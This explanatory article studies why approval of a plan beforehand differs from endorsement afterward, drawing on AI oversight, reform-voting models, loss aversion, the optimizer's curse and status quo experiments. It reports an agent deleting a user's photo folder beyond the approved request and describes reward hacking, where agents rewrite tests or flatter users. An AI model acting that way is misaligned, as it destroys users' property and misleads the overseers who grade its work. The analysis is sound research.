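# Gaps between approving a plan beforehand and endorsing its outcome afterward

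## Judging a plan before and after it is carried out

People judge a plan beforehand from a description and their own guesses about what will follow, and afterward they can see the result. The two judgments often differ. A town may fight a new road charge and later come to like it, or a couple may order a kitchen and end up hating it. Economists and psychologists have long studied such reversals. They now matter for artificial intelligence too, because much of the oversight of AI systems consists of someone approving an action before it happens.

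In February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop. Cowork, which the AI company Anthropic had introduced a month earlier, is an agent, a program built around a language model that carries out tasks on a computer. In an X post quoted by the technology site dev.ua, Davidov wrote that the agent asked permission to delete temporary Office files, that he gave it, and that the next thing he got was an "oops". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, Davidov alleged that the agent had deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the count at more than 15,000 pictures. In a screenshot that Futurism described, the agent explained that while reorganizing the photos, its script had run a delete command on what it took for a separate, empty folder. Apple's support staff later helped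 Davidov get the files back.

Davidov's approval was reasonable, since people rarely want to keep temporary Office files, and he would presumably approve the same request again. He regretted something that was not in the request. Anthropic requires Cowork users to select "Allow" before the agent can permanently delete any file, but this prompt only helps users who can tell from it what will be deleted.

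### The two judgments and their four combinations

Prior approval means judging a plan favourably from a description, before anyone carries it out. Later endorsement means judging the same plan favourably after living with its outcome, or at least seeing it. Economists and philosophers call the first judgment ex ante and the second ex post. Each judgment can be favourable or unfavourable, which gives four cases.

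| | Favourable after the outcome | Unfavourable after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Favourable beforehand** | Approved and endorsed | Approved-then-regretted |
| **Unfavourable beforehand** | Refused-then-endorsed | Refused, and rightly so |

The bottom row is mostly guesswork, because a plan that people refuse does not normally go ahead, so nobody finds out whether they would have been glad of it. The exceptions are cases where somebody overrides the refusal, as Stockholm's politicians did when they introduced a road charge against majority opinion. People find out at once when they have approved a bad plan, but without an override they never find out that they have refused a good one. Anyone who learns only from the mistakes they discover will therefore drift toward refusing more plans.

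The judgments can come apart for at least five reasons:

- The judge has wrong beliefs about the consequences. A homeowner approves an extension without realizing that it will darken the kitchen. Chance belongs here too, since a fair bet can still lose.
- The judge foresees the consequences correctly and mispredicts the feelings that they will bring. Someone expects to get used to a longer commute and never does. Psychologists call the prediction of one's own feelings affective forecasting.
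- The judge is attached to the present state. Status quo bias is a preference for the existing arrangement that goes beyond what its merits and the costs of change justify.
- Values change along the way. A person who moves to the country for the quiet may end up caring mainly about the garden, and judges the move by that.
- The description misleads. It may flatter the plan or leave out the part that matters, or it may be honest and fail to match what happens next, as with the temporary Office files.

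People sometimes judge a plan differently after it is carried out because the earlier judgment relied on a misleading description or false beliefs, and they now know more. But not every such disagreement involves a mistake. Attachment to the present state can make people reject a plan beforehand and want to keep its results afterward, so a rise in support could come from either better information or this attachment. People's values can also change without anyone having made an error. If the plan itself changed their values, their later approval is partly a result of the plan, which makes it questionable evidence in the plan's favour.

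### Where AI oversight asks for a yes in advance

An overseer is the person, or the AI system standing in for one, who decides whether to permit or reward an AI system's actions. For commercial agents, the overseer is usually the user, who approves a plan either before the agent carries it out or afterward.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has a plan mode in which it reads files, explores and writes a proposal. Anthropic explains that in most configurations the agent cannot edit the source until the user approves. The user can rewrite the plan, send it back, approve it and review each edit, or approve it and let the agent work in "auto mode", without routine prompts. A user who chooses auto mode approves a long string of actions that the plan only outlines. xAI's *Plan Mode* for its own coding agent also requires the user to approve a draft plan before edits begin. xAI recommends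 it for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and suggests skipping it for obvious bug fixes.

Users can also be asked to approve individual actions. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops before most file edits, operating system commands and network connections. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asks the user to confirm high-impact actions. Users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers, can choose to be prompted for every command outside a trusted set, only when the agent needs to go beyond a sandbox (a restricted area of the computer), or never. But prompts can come after the decision that mattered, as Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, and people may approve whatever an agent confidently recommends without checking it.

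Increasingly, the overseer is another AI model. OpenAI lets Codex users send eligible approval prompts to a reviewer agent. Recent versions of Claude Code start by default in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions before they run and blocks those that, for instance, go beyond what the user requested. Like a person, a reviewing model must judge a proposed command before its result exists. In another Claude Code mode, the agent edits files without asking and the user reviews the changes afterward. Even then, the user sees the altered files but not how the altered program will later affect its customers.

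### Ratings as rewards

Prior approval also enters AI systems much earlier and less visibly, during training. Reinforcement learning helps explain how. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates it with a thermostat that no one has programmed with a rule for when to heat the room. At each moment there is a state (the room is at 65°F), an action (heater on or off) and a reward (one point if the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F, zero otherwise). At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that turns states into actions, so that actions that lead to points become more likely. After many rounds, the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

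The thermostat's reward fits in one line. Nobody can write such a line for "a helpful answer", so developers of language models get the reward from people. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and in its classic form it has three steps:

1. Developers train a language model on example answers until it can follow instructions.
2. People compare alternative answers to the same question, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
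3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward the kind of answer that scores well. A penalty usually keeps it from straying too far from where it began.

If answer A scores *r*(A) and answer B scores *r*(B), then under the standard model the probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))). Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 percent. So the reward model predicts which answer people would pick when they see both, and everything the language model learns in the third step depends on that prediction.

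People usually rate an answer as soon as they have read it. Suppose a chatbot recommends a television and the shopper clicks on the thumbs-up before the television has arrived. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that the value of such advice lies in what happens once the shopper acts on it, so an immediate rating implicitly includes a forecast. Worse, the answer can influence that forecast. A chatbot that makes the television sound better than it is raises the shopper's expectations, and therefore the rating.

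Foresight feedback comes from raters who don't yet know the consequences. Hindsight feedback comes from raters who have seen the consequences, real or simulated. The distinction matters a great deal for advice on money or health and for nearly everything an agent does, but hardly at all for a limerick, where the whole outcome is the text the rater reads.

According to Lambert, RLHF is now one part of a longer process in which developers also reward models for results that a program can check, such as the answer to a maths problem. Developers can give that reward only once they have the outcome. But they can instead reward individual steps of reasoning, using what Lambert calls a process reward model. It typically marks each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and a step can be correct even if it leads nowhere. Rewarding an agent in this way amounts to giving prior approval one step at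 a time, since the overseer judges each step without waiting to see where it leads. However, developers can also label a step by letting the model continue from it several times and recording how those attempts end, in which case the score reflects outcomes too.

### Reward hacking

All these rewards stand in for something else. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passed unit tests (small programs that check other programs) for working code (Rogero 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). Reward hacking is earning a high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. For agents that use tools, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines it more specifically as exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation without accomplishing the intended task. An agent rewarded when tests pass might rewrite the tests, and a chatbot rewarded for satisfying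 users might flatter them.

The model need not intend to cheat for this to happen. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded, so a model rewarded for flattery becomes more flattering. The problem also tends to grow with training, and someone who watches only the reward model's score will miss it. Lambert describes a typical pattern in which that score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers improves at first and then declines.

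An agent can be rewarded when an overseer approves its plan or when the overseer endorses the result, and the agent can hack either reward. The easy way to do so is to make the plan or the result look better than it is. Rewarding results can also encourage methods that the overseer would have forbidden if asked, as long as the overseer ends up pleased.

### How large a gap, and in which direction

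In an invented example, an overseer considers 100 plans, approves 70 and refuses 30. Of the 70 that are carried out, she is happy with 60 afterward and regrets 10. Her records can't show whether she was too generous or too strict overall, because that also depends on what she would have thought of the 30 refused plans had they been carried out. If she would have disliked all 30, her judgments before and after disagree on 10 plans, and she was too generous. If she would have liked all 30, the judgments disagree on 40 plans, and she was too strict, since she approved 70 plans but would have endorsed 90. Overall, she approves too many plans if she would have liked fewer than ten of the refused ones, and too few if she would have liked more than ten.

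The size of the gap is the number of regretted approvals plus the number of mistaken refusals, and its direction depends on which number is larger. To measure both, researchers need cases where refused plans went ahead anyway, or another way to find out how people would have felt about them.

Even a complete count would not settle which judgment an overseer should rely on when the two differ. Someone deciding whether an agent may delete a folder must use the earlier judgment, even if it is flawed, because the later one comes after the folder is gone. A developer choosing what to reward in training can use either judgment, by rewarding the plan when the overseer approves it or by withholding the reward until the overseer has seen what the plan did.

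## Formal models of why the two judgments differ

Economists and decision analysts have modeled how people can reverse their judgment of a plan without having been careless. The models differ in the direction of the reversal. People who are unsure whether they will gain from a reform, or who dislike losses, may vote against it even though they would later vote to keep it. Someone who picks the best-looking of many plans tends to be disappointed by the result.

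### Voters who do not know whether they will gain

Suppose that 100 people vote on a reform that will give 51 of them 5 coins each and cost the other 49 one coin each. Everyone knows these totals, but only 49 of the winners know who they are. The remaining 51 people know that two of them will win and 49 will lose, so each expects

(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51 ≈ −0.76 coins.

All 51 vote no, and the reform fails even though it would have made the group 206 coins richer. If a government imposes it anyway, the two hidden winners find out they have won, and 51 people then vote to keep it.

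The mechanism comes from *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991), which uses different figures. In its example, 60 percent of people work in a sector that the reform will hurt, and a third of them will manage to move to the sector that benefits. In the end, 60 percent of the population gain 0.2 each and 40 percent lose 0.2 each. Beforehand, however, each person in the threatened sector has a one-in-three chance of gaining and an expected loss of 0.067, so a majority opposes the reform. Support rises from 40 percent beforehand to 60 percent afterward, a much larger swing than among the 100 voters, where only two people change their minds.

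Fernandez and Rodrik wanted to explain why business owners became the firmest supporters of trade reforms they had opposed. This happened after authoritarian governments opened their economies to trade in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Few owners could have known beforehand which firms would do well.

The same arithmetic can also lead people to approve a reform they later regret. In another of the paper's examples, 30 percent of people will gain 0.3 each and 70 percent will lose 0.067 each, but only 10 percent know that they will gain. Everyone else has an expected gain of 0.015, so the vote for the reform is unanimous. Afterward, the 70 percent who lost wish it had been rejected.

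In a single vote, then, uncertainty can lead voters to approve a reform they would later regret or refuse one they would later endorse. The bias toward refusal appears when people vote again. Once a bad reform is in place, the losers know who they are and can repeal it. When a reform is refused, voters don't learn who would have gained from it, so they refuse it again. The model therefore predicts that mistaken approvals will be short-lived, while mistaken refusals will last.

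Promising to compensate the losers may not win over the uncertain voters. The winners could afford the payments, since giving each loser 2 coins would cost 98 of the 255 coins that the winners gain in the 100-voter example. But once the reform is in place, the winners have a majority and can vote to stop paying, and the uncertain voters can foresee this.

In a comment that shares the paper's title, Ciccone (2004) showed that the bias toward refusal also depends on how people respond to the reform. In Fernandez and Rodrik's own trade model, workers pay to move into the growing sector, and some learn the full cost only partway through. They would have voted against the reform had they known that cost, but once they have paid it, they would vote to keep the reform. So uncertainty can also lead to a permanent reform that informed voters would have rejected. A poll on whether to keep the reform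 would count these workers as satisfied, even though they may be worse off than if it had never happened.

Ciccone also pointed out that a refused reform is not always a good one. If the stakes are reversed, so that 51 people gain one coin and 49 lose 5, and nobody knows which group they will be in, each voter expects to lose 1.94 coins and everyone votes no. If a government had forced the reform through, 51 people would have voted to keep it, although it left the group 194 coins poorer. A majority in favour afterward shows only that more people gained than lost, not how large the gains and losses were.

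The model assumes that voters care only about their own expected income, neither seek nor avoid risk, and cannot give a strong preference more weight than a weak one. Paetzel, Sausgruber and Traub (2014), in *Social Preferences and Voting on Reform*, tested it on 320 people voting in groups of five. Everyone started with 240 points. In one version, the reform would raise two known winners to 366 points. One of the other three players would also rise to 366 and two would fall to 171, but nobody knew who would gain. Each of the three therefore had an expected loss of 4 points, and the reform would fail if they all voted on that basis. It passed in 10 of 16 groups, and only two of those ten repealed it in a second vote.

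Many of those who stood to lose voted yes because the reform raised the group's total by a fifth. The model failed to account for this, although the expected loss was only 4 points in 240, and people might vote more selfishly with more at stake. The model did better with a reform that offered people a small expected gain even though most of them would lose. Eight of 16 groups passed it, and seven of the eight repealed it once they knew who had lost. Paetzel and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Cason and Mui, in which uncertainty did make reform less common, even when voting was costly.

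Outside the laboratory, researchers can test the model by looking at who changes sides. If the model is right, the people who come to support a reform are those who were unsure beforehand whether they would gain, and then did. The model can't explain why people who knew from the start that they would gain opposed the reform anyway. Under the model, people who lost also have no reason to start supporting the reform, unless they have already paid to adapt to it.

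### A reference point that moves

Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, proposed that people judge options as gains and losses from a reference point, often the present state, and that losses affect them more than gains (loss aversion). Changing the reference point can reverse people's preferences.

Suppose a city wants to close a street to cars. One resident knows in advance that the quiet will be worth 10 to her and that the parking she would lose is worth 6. If losses count double, the closure scores 10 − 2 × 6 = −2, and she opposes it. The city closes the street anyway, and after a year she is used to the quiet. Reopening the street would now give her back the parking but take away the quiet, and that loss would count double. The reopening scores 6 − 2 × 10 = −14, so she opposes it much more strongly than she opposed the closure, even though her tastes and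 information have not changed.

More generally, suppose that a plan brings a gain *g* and a loss *l*, and that losses count *w* times as much as equal gains, where *w* is greater than 1. Beforehand, a person refuses the plan if *g* is less than *w* × *l*. Once she is used to it, she wants to undo it only if *l* is greater than *w* × *g*. She will therefore refuse a plan beforehand but want to keep it afterward if its gain is between *l*/*w* and *w* × *l*. If *w* is 2, this range runs from half the loss to twice the loss.

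| Gain | Loss | Score for adopting | Score for undoing later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | +3 | −24 | Approved and kept |
| 10 | 6 | −2 | −14 | Refused, then defended |
| 6 | 10 | −14 | −2 | Refused, then defended |
| 4 | 10 | −16 | +2 | Refused, and undone if imposed |

A plan with a gain of 6 and a loss of 10 is bad even if gains and losses count equally, but under loss aversion people will still defend it once they are used to it. If loss aversion explains why support for a policy rises, the rise doesn't prove that the policy was good, because support would rise for good and bad policies alike, as long as they were not too bad.

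In the model, a person can refuse a plan and later endorse its outcome, but cannot approve a plan and later regret it. A person approves a plan only if the gain is more than *w* times the loss, and later wants it undone only if the loss is more than *w* times the gain. Both conditions cannot hold when *w* is at least 1.

Alesina and Passarelli (2015), in *Loss Aversion in Politics*, model majority rule among voters like this resident. The voters disagree about how much they want of some policy, such as a tax that pays for public services. Without loss aversion, the median voter's preferred level wins, whatever the starting level. With loss aversion, a band of voters in the middle prefer exactly the level they already have, and the band widens as losses weigh more. If the median voter is in that band, the policy stays the same. When a change passes, an even larger majority opposes changing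 the policy again. Unlike Fernandez and Rodrik's model, this one does not depend on uncertainty.

People who look far enough ahead should be less prone to this. A resident who realizes that she will get used to the closed street can expect a score of −2 in the first year and 10 − 6 = +4 in each later year, once she no longer feels the missing parking as a loss. Over two years the total is +2, so the closure is worthwhile. In Alesina and Passarelli's model, voters with longer horizons are more willing to accept change, and older voters resist it more. But voters may underestimate how fast they will adapt, an error that psychologists call projection bias. Such voters choose smaller changes than they otherwise would, then adapt sooner than they expected and become willing to go further.

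The resident refuses the closure only because she scores the quiet and the parking separately. If she nets them first and sees a single gain of 4, she approves the closure and keeps it. Her judgment also depends on what she compares the result with. Alesina and Passarelli use the status quo, but they acknowledge that people may instead compare a policy with what they expected or hoped for. A resident who expected quiet worth 15 and got 10 might feel that she had lost 5, which makes regret possible again.

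Giving people accurate information beforehand can help distinguish the two explanations. If voters in the reform example learned in advance who would win, the two hidden winners would vote yes and the gap would vanish. The resident already knows what the closure will bring her, so telling her again would change nothing. If accurate information beforehand closes a gap, that counts against loss aversion as the cause. So does a sudden jump in support on the first day, before people have had time to get used to the change. Whether people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains is a question for experiments.

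### Choosing the best-looking of many plans

Suppose an overseer compares ten plans and approves the one that looks best to her. Her estimates are right on average, but each contains some error. A plan is more likely to rank first if she has overrated it, so the plan she approves will usually be worse than she thinks. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

A simple example of the optimizer's curse, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options that are each worth exactly zero. The estimates of their value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option and expects it to be worth its estimate is disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54.

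Real plans differ in value, so a more realistic model lets the true values vary too. If the true values and the errors each independently follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then the estimates, which are the sum of the two, have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten estimates then averages 1.54 × 1.41 ≈ 2.18. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from real differences between plans and half from error, so the plan with the highest estimate is worth on average only half its estimate, or about 1.09.

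With 1,000 plans, the winner's estimated value is about 4.58 and its true value is about 2.29. Searching more widely has more than doubled both the value of the chosen plan and the disappointment. Gelman (2026) stresses in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate and not in the choice. The overseer was right to pick the plan that looked best, but she should have expected less of it.

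An overseer who is disappointed by a plan will also regret approving it if its true value turns out to be less than its cost. Suppose that each of the ten plans costs 1.5. A plan with an estimate of 2.18 appears comfortably worth the cost, but there is about a 72 percent chance that its true value is below 1.5. The optimizer's curse therefore predicts that overseers will approve some plans and later regret them. A wider search does not always make this more common. If the cost stays at 1.5, the best of 1,000 plans, with an estimate of 4.58, has only about a 13 percent chance of being worth less than it costs. But an overseer who trusts that estimate might agree to pay 4 for the plan, and she would then almost certainly regret it.

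### Why cheap plans make the curse worse

A committee might compare three or four proposals, but an AI system can draft 1,000, score them and show the overseer only the winner, with no sign of the search that produced it. If she judges that plan as if it were the only one drafted, she will expect too much of it, because a plan that outscored 999 others probably did so partly through scoring error.

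Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in AI systems that revise themselves. In each round, one of Alibaba's Qwen language models wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the best of them replaced the current version if it scored higher on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions not used for selection. When selection relied on 16 questions, the final version's score on them was 13 to 20 percentage points too high. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points too high. More careful evaluation helps a great deal, but here it required 16 times as many questions, and an overseer who reads plans herself can't easily do 16 times the work.

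The curse can arise even if the overseer sees one plan at a time. Hu and Tang consider a change that is harmful by exactly one standard deviation of the measurement error. Such a change usually looks harmful, so nobody accepts it. About 16 percent of the time it looks beneficial, and then its measured value is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. If most of the plans that reach an overseer are bad, the ones she approves will include many that she has badly overrated.

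Smith and Winkler found that the curse is milder when the options are far apart in value, since the best one then usually wins on merit. Disappointment falls more slowly than they first reported, however. After a reader spotted an error in their simulation, they published a correction (Smith and Winkler 2007). For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. Errors that the plans share also reduce the curse. If ten plans all rest on the same mistaken cost figure, the mistake doesn't help any one of them win, although the overseer will still be wrong about all ten.

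Assuming a normal distribution is itself optimistic, because it makes huge errors very rare. If ten of the 1,000 plans contain a misleading detail that makes the overseer overrate them by 10 points, one of those ten will almost certainly win. It will appear to be worth about 12.18 but will actually be worth about 1.09, no more than the best-looking of ten ordinary plans, so considering the other 990 will have gained nothing. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a more extreme mathematical example, in which a statistical model fits its data accurately, but the treatment it ranks highest lies where the data are sparse, and the entire predicted benefit is an illusion. An overseer may likewise judge the plans she usually sees well but misjudge a strange one found by a long search. This can happen even if the system proposing the plans hasn't learned to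 make them look good, which would add to the problem.

### What shrinking the estimates corrects

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, meaning what one would expect of a typical plan before examining this one. In the normal case, this pulls each estimate toward the average. The share of its distance from the average that an estimate should keep is

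variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

In the worked example this factor is 1 / (1 + 1), or one half, so the overseer's estimate falls from 2.18 to 1.09 for the best of ten plans and from 4.58 to 2.29 for the best of 1,000. Her estimates now match what she will get on average. If a plan must be worth more than 1.5 to justify carrying it out, she rejects the best of ten and accepts the best of 1,000.

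Shrinking can change the order of the estimates only when some are less reliable than others. Suppose an unfamiliar plan has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 3, and a familiar one has an estimate of 1.2 with an error variance of 0.25. The unfamiliar plan's estimate shrinks to a quarter of its original value, or 0.75, while the familiar plan's shrinks to four fifths, or 0.96, so the familiar plan now ranks higher. An overseer should therefore be most sceptical of impressive plans that she finds hard to judge.

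Shrinking is better at correcting expectations than at improving choices. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 questions, it reduced the average error in the winners' measured advantage from 5 percentage points to 0.6. But their more cautious acceptance rules did not produce better final instructions than keeping whatever scored higher. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared several other corrections in simulated experiments in *Valuing Winners* and found that no method was best for every purpose. Picking the option with the highest uncorrected average worked best for avoiding an inferior choice. Corrections could also make the estimates so variable that a manager could no longer tell whether the winner was worth adopting.

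The remedy also needs a prior, and Ben-Haim asks where it would come from. An overseer could compare her past estimates with how the plans turned out, but she has outcomes only for plans she approved, which are not typical. A prior based on ordinary errors would also correct too little for extraordinary ones. Halving the estimate of 12.18 for the misleading plan still leaves 6.09, more than five times what the plan is worth.

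An overseer could test whether selection explains why plans disappoint by estimating the value of some plans and then carrying out a few of them at random. If these fall as far short of her estimates as the highest-rated plans do, she is too optimistic about plans in general, and the optimizer's curse is the wrong explanation. That explanation would also be doubtful if the highest-rated plans from groups of 1,000 disappointed her no more than those from groups of ten, unless she had judged the larger groups more accurately.

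## Experiments on the preference for leaving things as they are

If loss aversion works as the models above assume, people will defend whatever arrangement they have, and would have defended a different one if they had started with it. Researchers can test this by offering different people the same options and varying only which option is the current arrangement. People who judge the options only on their merits should choose the same way whichever one is current.

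### Calling one option the status quo

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. In one question, the student has inherited money from a great-uncle and must choose among shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In the neutral version, the inheritance is a sum of money. In the other versions, the great-uncle had already invested much of the money in one of the four options, and the student reads that switching would cost next to nothing. Each student saw only one version.

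The other questions had the same structure. These are some of the results from versions with four options:

| Option | Chosen when it was the status quo | Chosen in the neutral version | Chosen when another option was the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Spending 70% of a safety budget on cars and 30% on roads | 52% | 18% | 16% |
| A college job on the East Coast | 65% | 52% | 29% |
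| A red car | 53% | 22% | 15% |
| A large, dense prison | 34% | 27% | 33% |

In 46 of the 66 comparisons across all the versions, an option was most popular as the status quo and least popular as an alternative to it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarized the results by saying that if a share *n* of people choose an option in the neutral version, about 0.17 + 0.83*n* choose it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83*n* when another option is. An option that would attract half of people in the neutral version therefore gets about 59 percent as the status quo and 41 percent as an alternative. Unpopular options gain the most from being the status quo. For example, one that would attract 9 percent in the neutral version rises to about 25 percent.

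The students answered hypothetical questions for no pay, and the effect was less consistent when they had chosen the status quo themselves. In one task, they leased aircraft for an imaginary airline in two consecutive years and could change the fleet at no cost. First-year choices clearly influenced second-year choices in two versions of the task but not in the other two.

In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with two samples of 311 and 316 American online workers, after registering their hypotheses and methods. They calculated that the original study had, on average, only a 57 percent chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. The bias reappeared in three of the four questions. For the safety budget, presenting an option as the status quo multiplied the odds that people chose it by at least 2.5 in both samples, enough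 to raise its share from 20 percent to about 38 percent. In the second sample, the multiplier ranged from 1.8 to 4.9 for college jobs and from 1.7 to 3.2 for investments, though some of the investment results could have been due to chance.

Car color was the exception. The first sample showed no significant preference for the status quo color, and the second showed one for only two of the four colors. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people know which colors they like and can easily change their order by telling the dealer. A new job or budget is more likely to have hidden drawbacks and raise doubts. People may also assume that whoever set the existing budget had reasons for it, a possibility that Samuelson and Zeckhauser acknowledged. Some of the preference for the status quo may therefore be a sensible guess about facts that the question leaves out.

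### Health plans and pensions

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked for the bias in real decisions. Harvard employees could change their health plan every year, but only about 3 or 4 percent usually did. People may stay with a plan because they like it, so the low switching rate alone doesn't show a bias. New employees provide a comparison, since they have no plan to stay with. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 23 percent of recent arrivals chose the long-established standard Blue Cross plan, compared with 43 percent of those who had enrolled before 1980. In every age group, long-standing employees were about two to four times as likely as recent arrivals to have it.

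However, leaving Blue Cross could mean giving up a familiar doctor. When a cheaper Blue Cross plan that kept the free choice of doctor became available in 1985, 466 members of the standard plan moved to it, more than half of all transfers that year. Members were evidently willing to change plans when they could keep their doctors. The wish to keep a doctor therefore explains the health plan data as well as an irrational attachment to the existing plan does.

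University staff who saved for retirement with TIAA-CREF divided their contributions between a fund of shares and a fund of bonds and similar investments. Every year, they could change the split for future contributions at no cost. Only 28 percent had ever done so, although the average participant had been in the scheme for 12 years. Yet new participants chose much the same split as existing ones of the same age. Among people in their thirties, 49 percent of new participants and 48 percent of existing ones split their contributions equally. There is therefore little sign that inertia left people with a split they would not have chosen afresh. Their first choice may not have been a good one, since only a third of those surveyed considered it informed and a quarter called it a guess.

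### Buying and selling mugs

Owning something may also make people reluctant to give it up, a tendency that the economist Richard Thaler named the endowment effect in 1980. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave mugs that cost $6 in the campus shop to half of a class of 44 Cornell students and let the students trade. The students who valued the mugs most were as likely to have received one as not, so about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. No more than four did in any of the four rounds of trading. The median owner wanted $5.25 for a mug, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75.

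At a price of $4, then, the typical student without a mug would refuse to buy one, and the typical student with a mug would refuse to sell it. This resembles, on a small scale, refusing a plan and then endorsing its outcome. In a further experiment, Kahneman and colleagues added a group of choosers, who had no mug and could take either a mug or a sum of money. Choosers and sellers faced the same choice, since both would leave with either a mug or cash. But the median seller wanted at least $7.12, while the median chooser preferred the cash once it exceeded $3.12, close to the $2.87 that buyers would pay. Having the mug had raised its value to the sellers, and reluctance to spend money explained little of the gap.

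Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler challenged this interpretation in 2005. They suspected that participants misunderstood the task and haggled out of habit, asking high prices as sellers and offering low ones as buyers. In their experiments, they explained why naming an honest price was the best strategy, gave participants paid practice and kept their answers anonymous. With these precautions, the gap disappeared for mugs.

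Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden (2011) also found no gap between buying and selling prices for mugs under Plott and Zeiler's procedures, but they found a persistent one for lottery tickets. Dietmar Fehr, Rustamdjan Hakimov and Dorothea Kübler (2015) then reported that they had failed to replicate Plott and Zeiler's result for mugs. Many experiments have found a gap, but its size depends on the goods and the procedure, and economists still disagree about how much of it comes from loss aversion. The mug experiments are therefore weak support for the assumption that losses always count about twice as much as gains.

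### The reversal test

These experiments detect a bias by comparing groups of people, so a person cannot use them to learn whether her own objection to a change is biased. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check. Their main example is a safe and affordable treatment that would make people more intelligent.

Suppose someone thinks that raising human intelligence would do more harm than good. The reversal test has two steps:

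1. Ask her whether lowering everyone's intelligence would be better. She will probably answer that it would be worse.
2. Ask her why the present level should be better than both a higher and a lower one. Intelligence could take many values, and it would be a coincidence if the current one happened to be the best available. If she can't give a good reason, she should suspect status quo bias.

She may have a good reason, so Bostrom and Ord added a double reversal test, which imagines the same change coming about in another way:

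1. A pollutant enters the water supply and will lower everyone's score on intelligence tests from 100 to 90. Should people take a treatment that permanently adds 10 points, so that they stay at 100? She will probably say yes.
2. Years later, the pollutant starts to disappear. The treatment still works, so scores will rise to 110 unless somebody intervenes. Should people do something to stay at 100? She will probably say no.
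3. If she would rather let scores rise to 110 than keep them at 100, she has a reason to favour the treatment even if there had never been a pollutant.

(The scores are added here for illustration.)

One objection is that a more intelligent population would have to make costly changes, such as redesigning its schools. Bostrom and Ord reply that these costs are temporary, while the benefits last. The double reversal test also includes these costs, because schools would have to change in the same way once the water cleared. It leaves out the cost of the treatment, which people have already paid for by the second step. This omission matters little in their example, which assumes that the treatment is cheap and safe, but it matters more for the many real plans that are expensive and risky.

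A second objection is that nobody can foresee what such a change would do. Bostrom and Ord answer that the unforeseen effects could be good as well as bad, and that staying at the present level has its own risks. A score of 110 would be just as untried if it came about because the water cleared. Someone who accepts it in that case can't reject it beforehand merely because it is unfamiliar.

The present state may also contain information. If evolution has settled on a certain level of intelligence, perhaps more would have had drawbacks. Bostrom and Ord respond that evolution favoured whatever helped people reproduce in past conditions, which is different from what makes their lives go well today. A larger brain needed more food and made childbirth more dangerous, but food is now easier to get and surgeons can deliver babies. This reply is convincing for intelligence because the old constraints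 are known, but it is weaker for an old rule or piece of software that has survived for reasons nobody remembers.

Bostrom and Ord conclude that, without status quo bias, the case for enhancing intelligence is very strong if one judges by consequences. But the answers in the double reversal test can be biased too. In the second step, intelligence scores rise if people do nothing, so someone who dislikes intervening will let them rise, whatever she thinks of the result. She may also value some existing things for their own sake, as people do when they would not trade an old wood for a slightly better new one. Even if the test reveals that someone can't defend her objection, it can't show that she would be glad of the change.

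### Letting a coin decide

To find out whether people are glad of changes they hesitated to make, a researcher has to get some of them to go ahead. In *Heads or Tails* (2020), the economist Steven Levitt did this with a website that offered to toss a coin for people struggling with a decision. The decisions ranged from whether to leave a job or a partner to whether to get a tattoo. For simplicity, heads here means making the change and tails means not making it.

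About 165,000 people visited the site in the year after it opened in January 2013, and Levitt obtained 22,511 usable tosses. The most common major questions were whether to quit a job (2,186 tosses) and whether to break up (1,686). Most participants came through media linked to *Freakonomics*, Levitt's popular economics franchise, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later. Before the toss, about 30 percent had named a friend or relative he could survey.

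A surprising number of people followed the coin. After two months, those who got heads were 25 percentage points more likely to report having made the change than those who got tails. On important questions, as rated by people outside the study, the difference was only 11 points. People were more likely to follow tails than heads at first. At two months, half of those who got heads had made the change, while three quarters of those who got tails had not. By six months, about 60 percent of each group had followed the coin.

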